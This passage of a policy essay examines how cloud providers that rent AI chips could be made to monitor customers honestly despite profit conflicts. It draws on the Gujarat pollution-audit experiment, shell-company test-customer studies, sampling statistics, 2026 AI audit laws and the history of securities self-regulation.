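5. **Day 21.** A committee of legal, security and compliance staff clears the customer, restricts the account or suspends it. Nobody who manages sales is a member. If the committee hasn't decided by the end of the day, the suspension starts automatically.
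6. **Afterwards.** The chief executive can overrule the decision, but only in writing and with reasons. The board's compliance committee receives a copy within two working days.

By day 21 the training run has lasted five weeks and completed about 40 per cent of 10²⁶ operations, so the provider can still stop it before it reaches that total. The automatic suspension matters most, because anyone who wants to keep the customer has to sign a written decision. In an ordinary firm the account stays open until somebody acts, so that person would only have to delay the decision.

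Hiding the customer's identity from the analyst would help only a limited amount, because so few customers rent 39,000 chips that she could probably guess which one this is.

Reviewers can also use the provider's case log to compare its treatment of small and large customers. Suppose it restricted 30 per cent of small customers after an alert but only 5 per cent of large ones, and took nine days to decide about small customers and 60 about large ones. These figures wouldn't prove favouritism, since large customers may have better explanations, written by their lawyers, but they would help a reviewer choose which files to read. An empty list of overruled alerts also needs a closer look. Managers may agree with every analyst, or analysts may have stopped raising cases they expect to lose.

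Employees outside the monitoring team may know things that the software can't detect. The settlement requires an anonymous hotline for staff and customers, and the firm must keep every complaint and record what it decided. Anonymity does little to protect staff at a cloud provider if only three engineers work on a customer's account, because their manager can guess who called. Those engineers need protection against retaliation and a lawful way to reach someone outside the firm.

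### Preserve the right to suspend

The procedure stops at day 14 if the contract doesn't let the provider restrict the account. Standard terms usually allow this, but large customers negotiate their own. Under Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to suspend the Israeli government's access.

Contracts should let the provider suspend a customer on reasonable suspicion, as well as terminate for a proven violation. Suspending the $400 million customer for 14 days costs the provider about $15 million in revenue, while closing the account would cost it $420 million in profit. A provider that can only terminate must choose between doing nothing and taking the larger loss, usually before it knows enough to justify termination.

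A customer can weaken the provider's right to suspend service without removing it. Suppose the contract makes the provider pay $200 million if a suspension turns out to be unjustified. A provider that is 80 per cent sure that a suspension is justified then faces an expected cost of $40 million on top of the lost revenue, and will probably wait for more evidence. A better clause protects the provider from damages if it followed its written procedure in good faith, and requires it to restore service quickly once the customer has answered its questions.

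The contract should also let the provider suspend one service at a time while preserving the customer's data. A hospital can then keep its patient records system running while the provider investigates a cluster of AI chips. The contract should require the customer to disclose its owners and, where the law makes this relevant, its own customers.

Sales staff may give up these clauses to win a contract, as Nimbus suggests. The head of monitoring should therefore approve any change to them before the contract is signed and keep a list of customers with special terms.

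### Everyone inside depends on the same profits

None of these safeguards removes the conflict of interest, because the provider still pays the people who operate them. Suppose the head of monitoring owns $2 million of the company's shares. At a large, diversified provider, losing one customer might cut the share price by 1 per cent and cost her $20,000. At a neocloud that depends on a few customers, losing one might cut the price by 40 per cent, and she would lose $800,000 and perhaps her job. Paying her in cash instead of shares would reduce her financial loss but wouldn't protect her job. Internal safeguards are therefore weakest at the providers with the most to lose from enforcement.

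Boards have the same problem, and so does an oversight committee like Nvidia's, unless its outside experts can act without the company's approval. Personal liability still gives directors a reason to pay attention. In August 2025, Cencora's directors agreed to settle for more than $111 million with pension funds that accused them of ignoring years of warning signs about opioids, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cencora Directors Reach $111 Million Deal on Opioid Claims* (2025). The 2022 terms require the board to record in its minutes that it reviewed the quarterly monitoring reports, which makes it harder for a director to claim later that she wasn't told.

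The opioid settlement can't show whether independent monitoring staff change outcomes. The three firms accepted the same terms at the same time, and opioid prescribing had already been falling for years, so a drop in shipments after 2022 would be weak evidence that the staff made a difference.

Mortgage lending offers a cleaner comparison. The economist Tobias Berg studied a large European bank whose risk managers reviewed only the loan applications that scored on the risky side of a cut-off. Applications just either side of the cut-off were otherwise nearly alike, and Berg found that the review reduced defaults by more than half. This is good evidence that a second person who doesn't earn money from the sale can improve decisions. But a bank loses its own money when a borrower defaults, so its managers wanted the reviewers to succeed. A cloud provider has less reason to want this, because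 most of the harm from misuse of its chips falls on other people.

A large provider could randomly send half of its alerts to analysts who can see what the customer pays and half to analysts who can't, then compare how often each group restricts an account. There are too few giant customers for a reliable result about them, but a clear difference among mid-sized customers would show that revenue was influencing the decisions.

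## Arrange outside checks and tests

A cloud provider's board and its head of monitoring both depend on the provider's profits, so someone outside the company has to test their work. Hiring an auditor doesn't solve this problem if the provider chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, because the auditor then depends on the provider for income, much as the provider depends on a large customer.

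Suppose an audit firm makes $400,000 a year in profit from a provider and expects to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report that loses the contract would cost the firm $4 million in profit. The firm can avoid this without lying, by reading only the files the provider suggests or by accepting an explanation that someone with no stake in the contract would question. Providers that want a clean report will then seek out this firm, and stricter firms will lose business.

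Credit ratings have the same problem, because companies that issue bonds often pay for their own ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

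Lawmakers can change who picks the auditor, who pays and who re-inspects the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tried one with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The rules already included some safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

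Plants still paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. The researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements for 24,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

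- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. This is a back-check, a second, independent inspection of a random sample of cases that a first inspector has already reported on.
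- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants, which let them measure how much auditors misreported under each system.

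Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while back-checks found 59 per cent. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to between 5 and 6 readings in every 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

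Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less solid than the one on false reports because several very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used penalties. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the plant expected a serious penalty, and a cloud provider would probably respond the same way.

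### Which change did the work

The 80 per cent fall can be attributed only to the package as a whole, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together and had too few plants to test each one separately, though they offer some weaker evidence on individual parts.

| Change | Evidence that it worked by itself |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None |
| Fixed fee from a common pool | None, and a richer auditor isn't automatically an honest one, since the same firms reported differently under the two systems |
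| Back-checks | Tentative: after a recent back-check, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system |
| Pay for accuracy | Moderate: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time |

The parts probably depend on one another, so a government that copies only one can't expect the Gujarat result. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip some of them, whoever made the appointment.

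Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Adapt the audit to a cloud provider

A regulator could charge every large cloud provider a levy, use the money to pay auditors a fixed fee, and assign auditors to providers at random. A second firm that does no provider audits of its own would repeat a fifth of the auditors' work.

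Suppose an auditor reads 100 case files and falsely passes five of them. If a second firm re-reads 20 files at random, it has a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. If the auditor falsely passes only one file, the chance is 20 per cent. A penalty such as removal from the regulator's list could be enough to deter the auditor even then.

Some details would have to differ from Gujarat. An auditor needs longer to understand a data centre than a boiler chimney, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A single three-year term would allow this without the prospect of renewal. There may also be few qualified auditors, some of whom sell consulting to the same providers. The regulator should bar an auditor from other work for the provider during the term and for some years afterwards.

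Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy, because two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a customer's explanation was good enough, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. A bonus should therefore depend on facts, such as whether the file contains an ownership check and whether the chip-hours match the invoices. If it depended on judgement, auditors would try to guess the second firm's opinion.

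An audit of case files also misses customers the provider never opened a case on. Somebody has to pose as a customer to find out how often this happens.

### What happened when researchers posed as customers

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested know-your-customer checks at firms that sell shell companies. Zimmerman explains in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that a shell company can hold bank accounts, own property and sue in court. If nobody can trace it to its real owners, criminals can use it to hide money. A company under export restrictions could also use one to rent chips.

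International standards require the private firms that sell shell companies to establish who their customers are. Governments wrote these standards into law fairly quickly, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out in *Global Shell Games* that compliance depends mainly on the firms. Reading the law is therefore a poor way to find out whether anybody follows it.

Sharman's account in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes how researchers tested whether firms that form and sell shell companies followed the rules on checking customers. The researchers invented 21 customers and sent the firms thousands of emails.

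The emails varied at random, so the researchers could see what made firms stricter or laxer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, used six versions on 1,793 firms, changing what the email said about money, the law and the risk the customer posed. The team's public report, *Global Shell Games*, compares the results with those of a placebo email that contained none of these additions:

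- Firms were less likely to reply to a customer with possible links to terrorism, and less likely to offer that customer an anonymous company.
- Reminding firms of the rules made them no more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties.
- When the customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules, far fewer firms asked for certified identity documents.

The last result is direct experimental evidence that money can weaken a seller's checks. It also suggests that a letter reminding cloud providers of their duties would achieve little.

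In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that a substantial number were willing to flout the standards. Surprisingly, firms in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than those in tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded to emails that cited international law. A regulator shouldn't assume that a provider checks its customers well just because it is in a respectable country.

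These results have limits. A firm that never answered may have been refusing, and one that asked for nothing in its first email might have asked before completing the sale. Shell companies are also cheap, so the study can't show how a seller behaves when a contract is worth millions.

The method is easy to repeat, which makes it useful for judging a new law. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared repeated tests with a dataset of changes to countries' rules between 1990 and 2015.

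### Send test customers to cloud providers

A regulator could test cloud providers in a similar way. Some regulators already run such tests in simpler trades. American inspectors, for example, send teenagers into shops to see whether they can buy tobacco.

In one possible test, a company in Singapore asks a provider in Malaysia for 800 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in the US rule on remote access. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, the order would be worth about $1.15 million a month. The company's registration certificate is genuine, but its only listed owner is a nominee for an invented group in a restricted country, and it proposes to pay from another company's account. The provider passes if it asks who controls the company and refuses to go ahead without an answer. The tester withdraws before signing, so no chips sit idle.

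The regulator could then repeat the request for 8,000 chips at a similar provider, or at the same one a year later under another name. Both orders exceed the threshold and have the same hidden owner, so a provider that follows the rules should ask the same questions about both. If the regulator assigns the requests to providers at random, and providers consistently ask less about the $11.5 million order, revenue is probably influencing their checks.

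An official who applies under an invented name could break laws on fraud or false documents, so the tests need a clear legal basis. The cleanest solution is a law that authorises them and makes every covered provider agree in advance to unannounced tests. It should also include some limits:

- A judge or inspector general keeps a sealed list of the test companies. This lets testers prove who they are, and stops a real smuggler from claiming to be one.
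- The company registry creates the test companies officially, so that nobody has to forge a certificate.
- The tester applies as an ordinary customer would and doesn't pressure staff to break the rules.
- The regulator uses the results against the firm, not against the analyst who happened to receive the application.
- The tests don't take up more of the provider's time than they need to.

American officials would need the Malaysian government's cooperation to run such tests there. University researchers could run some of them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman had an ethics board's clearance for *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013), which covered 1,264 firms in 182 countries. But applying to rent chips can involve signing a contract and making false statements about ownership, so researchers would want legal protection first.

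Nobody can convincingly pretend to be a customer who spends $400 million a year, because the provider's executives would expect to know the company. The regulator could instead ask a real large customer to help. The customer might use a subsidiary missing from its ownership records to pay one invoice, or run a harmless job that looks like an undeclared training run. The regulator would then check whether the provider noticed and how it responded. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument for this approach, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it.

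### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a regulator sends a provider 30 test customers and the provider catches all of them. This sounds excellent, but the provider could still be missing nearly one in ten. If the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is:

*chance of catching all 30 = (1 − miss rate)³⁰*

| True miss rate | Chance of catching all 30 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
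| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Statisticians often rule out a miss rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, 30 tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a close approximation, which is 10 per cent here. To rule out miss rates above 1 per cent, the regulator would need about 300 tests without a miss.

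If the provider failed three of the 30 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. A regulator could combine the results of ten providers to get 300 tests, but the average might hide one very bad provider among nine good ones.

The calculation also assumes that the test customers resemble real offenders. Thirty applications with clumsy forgeries would show only that the provider can spot obvious fakes. The regulator should base its tests on methods that real customers have used to hide their ownership, and change the tests often enough that staff don't learn to recognise them.

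### Compare actions against small and large customers

If a provider's case log shows that it acts less often against large customers, a regulator needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose 30 per cent of alerts on small customers lead to a restriction or suspension, but the provider acted on four of its 40 alerts on large customers. At the same rate, it would have acted on about 12.

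If each alert on a large customer really had a 30 per cent chance of leading to action, exactly four actions would occur 0.20 per cent of the time, exactly three 0.05 per cent, and two or fewer 0.01 per cent. The total is about 0.3 per cent, or one chance in 390. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but favouritism isn't the only one left:

- Large customers may have better explanations.
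- Small customers may include more outright fraudsters, such as people who pay with stolen credit cards.
- Software may raise more false alarms about large accounts because they run more varied jobs.
- Account managers may settle problems with large customers informally, before anyone takes an action that appears in the statistics.
- The contracts of some large customers may not let the provider restrict them.

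The 40 alerts may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If they all came from four customers and the provider made one decision about each, the sample is four decisions rather than 40. A provider that acts in 30 per cent of cases would take no action against any of the four customers 24 per cent of the time, so a low number of actions would not be unusual.

A regulator who makes many comparisons will also find some odd results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no favouritism, the chance that at least one looks this extreme is about 5 per cent. The regulator should therefore decide which comparison matters before seeing the figures.

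The regulator could next have outside reviewers read all 40 of the large customers' cases and a random sample of small customers' cases, with names, prices and chip numbers removed where possible. If the reviewers would have acted on five of the large customers' cases, the provider's decision to act on four looks reasonable. If they would have acted on 12, the provider would have eight decisions to explain, and the regulator could start with the provider's internal record of overruled alerts.

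All providers should report these figures in the same form, with separate totals for alerts, customers and each type of action. Otherwise a provider could hide the gap by counting a polite email to a large customer as an action.

### Whom the new audit measures cover

Governments and companies adopted several AI audit measures in 2026, but the main American ones apply to AI developers and leave out cloud providers' monitoring of their customers.

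On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models". Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

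The external auditor would assess whether a company's controls on its own models work. Google also rents chips to other developers, but these promises don't commit it to an audit of how it monitors those developers. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. That apparently leaves each company to choose its own auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat.

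Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers firms that train frontier models. Many of its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. From 1 January 2028, these large developers must have an independent audit every year and publish a high-level summary of the report, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

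The developer still hires and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither may have a financial interest in the other and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. These rules prevent the crudest deals, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A cloud provider that trains frontier models could fall under the Illinois law as a developer, but the audit would cover its models, not its customers' use of rented chips.

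California signed two laws on 9 September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only those on it may sell certain audits. SB 813 adds a voluntary, government-approved tier of auditors. One of the sponsors said that industry can't "simply grade its own homework", in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A company that chooses to have one may be able to use it in its defence if it is sued over harm from its model.

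The state's independence rules bar an auditor from reviewing its own earlier work, or from taking on an audit if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. But the legislature weakened one rule. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final summary mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor could hope for a job offer soon after a favorable report.

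| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Does it cover monitoring of cloud customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody by law, though six companies have promised one | Apparently the company | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models, from 2028 | The developer | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The company that wants an audit | No |

The California law defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls on an AI system or model that state law requires. A cloud provider's identity checks on its customers don't fit that definition. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to open the register during 2027 and asked for advice on placing approved auditors inside AI companies, but that proposal is also about frontier developers.

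A separate California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). A legislature could place a similar duty on cloud providers and have the regulator choose the auditor by lot from California's register. Until one does, the closest thing to an outside check in the American rules is the chip supplier's duty to collect a data centre's customer records, but the supplier also has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell more chips.

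## Decide whether the seller should keep the monitoring job

Audits and test customers can show that a provider monitors badly, but they leave the job with a company that earns money from the customers it monitors. A government could give some or all of the job to someone else. It should first ask whether a private firm needs to do the monitoring at all, and then whether anyone could do it better than the seller.

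### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied when the law should punish gatekeepers, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company, for failing to stop their clients' misconduct. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists his four conditions, which amount to this:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
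2. Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could go.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Whether direct penalties work depends on the customer. A Chinese company that rents chips through a shell company in Singapore may have no assets that American officials can seize, and the officials may not know whom to fine. Refusing it service may be the only penalty that works. A large American AI developer has a known address, executives and plenty of money, so officials can fine it. But they lack evidence, which a provider can supply without punishing anyone.

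Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) adds that punishing gatekeepers makes sense only if it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is hard to show. If 15 American developers are large enough to need watching, assigning four government inspectors to each, at $300,000 a year per inspector, would cost $18 million a year. That may be less than it would cost every provider to build software that classifies customers' jobs. But inspectors can't visit every foreign company that might rent chips under a false name, so customer checks by providers are much better value in those cases.

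Kraakman's second condition holds for hidden ownership and undeclared training runs. It doesn't hold for hacking, which providers already have good reasons to stop.

The third condition is the doubtful one. A provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but the customer may go to another provider, build its own data centre or move to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could limit this by refusing advanced chips to countries without proper oversight. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making chips.

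It is also doubtful that a provider *will* act. Kraakman was writing about people who are not the main beneficiaries of the misconduct, and Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, says that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from it. But a provider that charges by the hour earns millions of dollars from a large forbidden training run. This doesn't rule providers out, since accountants also take money from dishonest clients, but a government can't simply assign providers the duty and trust them to perform it.

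Providers can easily check facts they already hold, such as who pays and how many chips each customer rents, but anything that requires reading code or data is harder to check. The law can also unintentionally discourage detection. Zittrain describes two American court cases about defamatory messages on early online services. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed the company couldn't screen what its users posted. In 1995 a court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because it did screen messages, and acknowledged that the company might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

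Kraakman's three types of gatekeeper are useful for deciding how much to ask of a provider. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected misconduct, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone works closely with a client and influences its behaviour. Cloud providers can act as whistleblowers by reporting large training runs, and as bouncers by turning away customers with forbidden owners. They would make poor chaperones for an AI developer's safety work, because they can't see most of it and may be selling a rival model.

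### The case for the seller

American stock exchanges have long policed the brokers who trade on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* gives three reasons Congress left the job with the exchanges: direct federal regulation would have cost too much, the exchanges understood complicated trading practices better than officials did, and they could set higher standards than the law required.

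All three apply to cloud providers, which already have the data and the engineers who understand it. Microsoft's terms of service let it restrict Unit 8200 without waiting for a government to act. Heim and colleagues add that each provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few firms.

Nobody can replace the provider completely, because its staff control the machines. Even if a government agency decided to cut off a customer, the provider would have to carry out the decision. But a government can take away the provider's discretion over whom to investigate and what to do about them.

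Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes a broader trend of regulators making firms inspect and punish the companies they deal with. This helps agencies that are short of staff, but a badly designed system gives private firms power without accountability. A cloud provider with such power could be lenient with a partner or treat a rival unfairly.

### Alternatives to leaving it with the seller

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Who proposes it |
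|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and spot checks | Providers with poor checks stay in business | Inspectors, and a burden on small providers | Heim and colleagues |
| Metadata sent to the government | The provider decides what looks suspicious | Less privacy, and less trust from foreign customers | Heim and colleagues, for large training runs |
| Hardware that reports agreed facts | The provider can alter or withhold records | Unfinished technology, and reliance on chipmakers | Heim and colleagues |
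| Information barriers | The provider can use monitoring data against rivals | Warnings travel more slowly inside the firm | The SEC proposed a similar separation for exchanges |
| Limits on investing in customers | Enforcement reduces the value of the provider's shares | Less money for AI developers | Heim and colleagues |
| Independent body funded by a levy | The monitor needs the customer's business | A new institution that firms may challenge in court | Securities and futures regulation offers models |

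#### Licences and spot checks

Heim and colleagues suggest licensing cloud providers, as some governments do with water suppliers and other companies that run critical infrastructure. A regulator could then act against a provider for poor checks without proving what the provider knew about a particular customer. They also propose spot checks and a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips.

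A registry would make the spot checks much more useful. Suppose it shows that a provider has 50,000 H100s, but the provider's customer records account for only 41,000. The other 9,000 may be idle, broken, in use by the provider itself or rented to a customer missing from its records. An inspector can ask to see them. If a Chinese company were using them all, it would have nearly 12 times the access that the US rule on remote access allows without a licence.

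If the threshold for registration is too high, a provider could host a reportable training run without declaring its cluster. President Biden's revoked order allowed this. It required companies to declare computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used earlier, but 38,200 H100s could complete a reportable training run in 90 days.

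Licences favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a provider with $100 million in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it on compliance, while Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division would spend about 0.004 per cent. Licensing only providers with enough chips for a large training run would exempt most small ones.

#### Metadata sent to the government

A provider could send the government each very large customer's usage metadata every day. If 50 customers were above the threshold, this would produce 18,250 records a year, which a small team could analyse. The provider wouldn't have to decide whether a customer was suspicious, so its financial interest couldn't influence that decision.

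Heim and colleagues accept mandatory reports of large training runs. To protect privacy in other cases, they suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This exposes less customer data, but it lets the seller decide whether to report. Automatic reports are better for the few largest customers, as long as they contain only metadata.

Foreign customers may object to any reporting to the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers report on customers in closely allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would share some information with the United States.

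The US government also lacks some of the powers it would need, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. The government's emergency economic powers cover transactions with foreigners. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from American firms, but that act doesn't establish continuous monitoring.

Heim and colleagues would put a central authority in the Commerce Department, where officials could consider both the risks of AI and the opportunities for industry. The government would then have a dual role too, because the same department would promote American cloud companies and police them. A separate agency would avoid this dual role, but it would have to build the technical knowledge that the department's export officials already have.

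#### Hardware that reports agreed facts

A regulator that relies on a provider's reports has to trust the provider to be honest. Confidential computing could let the chips report to the regulator directly. For example, if a developer and a regulator agreed to share a job's operation count with the regulator, the chip would sign the count, and the provider couldn't change it without invalidating the signature.

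The seller could still disconnect the chip, so the regulator would have to investigate missing reports. If faults stopped 1 per cent of 38,200 chips from reporting on an ordinary day, reports from 382 chips would be missing. The regulator could tolerate that many and ask questions if the number rose to several thousand.

This takes away the provider's discretion over facts everyone has agreed on in advance. It doesn't help with a question nobody thought to ask, such as why a customer's invoices come from an unfamiliar company. It also requires trust in the chipmaker, which has its own sales to protect. Heim and colleagues want companies to develop the technology further so that it doesn't noticeably slow customers' work. For now, a regulator can test it alongside ordinary records but shouldn't depend on it.

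#### Information barriers

An information barrier stops one part of a company from seeing another part's information. A cloud provider could keep monitoring records on a separate system, bar its AI researchers and sales staff from it, and log everyone who opens a file. An auditor could then check whether anyone in the AI division had looked at a rival's training schedule.

A barrier protects rivals much better than it prevents leniency. An executive who manages both the cloud business and the AI division can still pressure the monitoring staff without seeing any files. Barriers can also obstruct monitoring. The SEC warned that exchange staff who wanted more trading might stop cooperating with regulatory staff. Information should therefore flow freely into the monitoring team but rarely out of it.

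If a rival still doesn't trust the provider, a regulator can offer it an alternative. Competitors of Nasdaq, the electronic stock market, once feared that they would have to post their prices on its new trading system while Nasdaq helped to regulate them. The SEC required another place to post prices before it allowed the launch. An AI developer that rents chips from a competitor could similarly have an independent examiner handle questions about its account, so the provider wouldn't see the answers.

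#### Limits on investing in customers

Heim and colleagues want rules that keep providers independent enough from their customers, and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest temptation to collude. They mention competition law as one tool and point out that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may do business on it.

In the invented case of a provider that owned a quarter of its $400 million customer, the provider would profit from looking away unless the chance of exposure was above 43 per cent. Capping the stake at 5 per cent would lower that threshold to 22 per cent, and banning shares altogether would lower it only to 14 per cent, because the provider would still want the rent. A limit on shares alone would be easy to avoid, because a provider can take a percentage of the developer's revenue instead, so the limit should cover any payment that depends on the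 developer's success.

The main drawback is that AI developers would lose some of their largest investors. Forcing existing investors to sell their stakes would also be slow and disruptive, so lawmakers might do better to apply a limit to new deals and require outside review of existing ones.

### How American stock markets moved the job

US law calls a private body that regulates its own members a self-regulatory organisation. Congress gave stock exchanges this status in 1934, after the 1929 crash and evidence that the New York Stock Exchange had failed to investigate market manipulation. In 1938 it let dealers who traded outside the exchanges form a similar body, which became the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD later created Nasdaq, so, like the exchanges, it ran a market and regulated the firms that used it.

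The exchanges' dependence on their members was an old problem. A study for the SEC in the early 1960s found that self-regulatory organisations naturally tended to protect members, and that their enforcement weakened without close government supervision.

In 1996 the SEC took action against the NASD for being too lenient with market makers, large firms that constantly offer to buy and sell shares, and too strict with small day-trading firms. Market makers had great influence over the NASD's boards and disciplinary committees. Under that influence, NASD staff subjected the day-trading firms to special inspections but were far less aggressive when market makers broke the rules. A cloud provider with a favoured partner could behave the same way.

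Competition and profit then added to the pressure. By 2004 several exchanges had become profit-seeking companies with shareholders. The SEC worried that they would spend too little on regulation, or use their regulatory powers against members that ran competing trading systems. Some exchanges also depended heavily on a few members. NSX, for example, received about 47 per cent of its transaction charges from one member in 2003, up from 29 per cent the year before.

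The SEC tried to protect regulatory staff inside the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had already appointed a chief regulatory officer who reported to a committee of independent directors, and the SEC proposed similar rules for the other exchanges. It also proposed to stop exchanges from using regulatory income to pay dividends. But it asked the public whether a regulatory department, which only costs the exchange money, could realistically resist pressure from the business side, and it invited comments on seven arrangements, including direct regulation by the SEC.

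In July 2007 the SEC approved a merger between the NASD and the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The new body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private non-profit organisation that regulates brokers. The NASD had already given up its ownership of Nasdaq, so FINRA doesn't need to attract trading to a stock exchange. The exchanges kept some duties to police trading on their own markets, so regulation is not fully separate from running an exchange.

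FINRA still gets its money from the firms it regulates, but it has thousands of them, so it can afford to expel one. A levy on cloud providers would come from far fewer firms. If each paid according to its market share, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would pay about two-thirds of the total. A body that had to negotiate its budget with them would be in much the same position as NSX, so the law should set the levy and make it compulsory.

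Money isn't an obstacle. A body with 100 employees at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the revenue of Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division.

#### The legal challenges to FINRA

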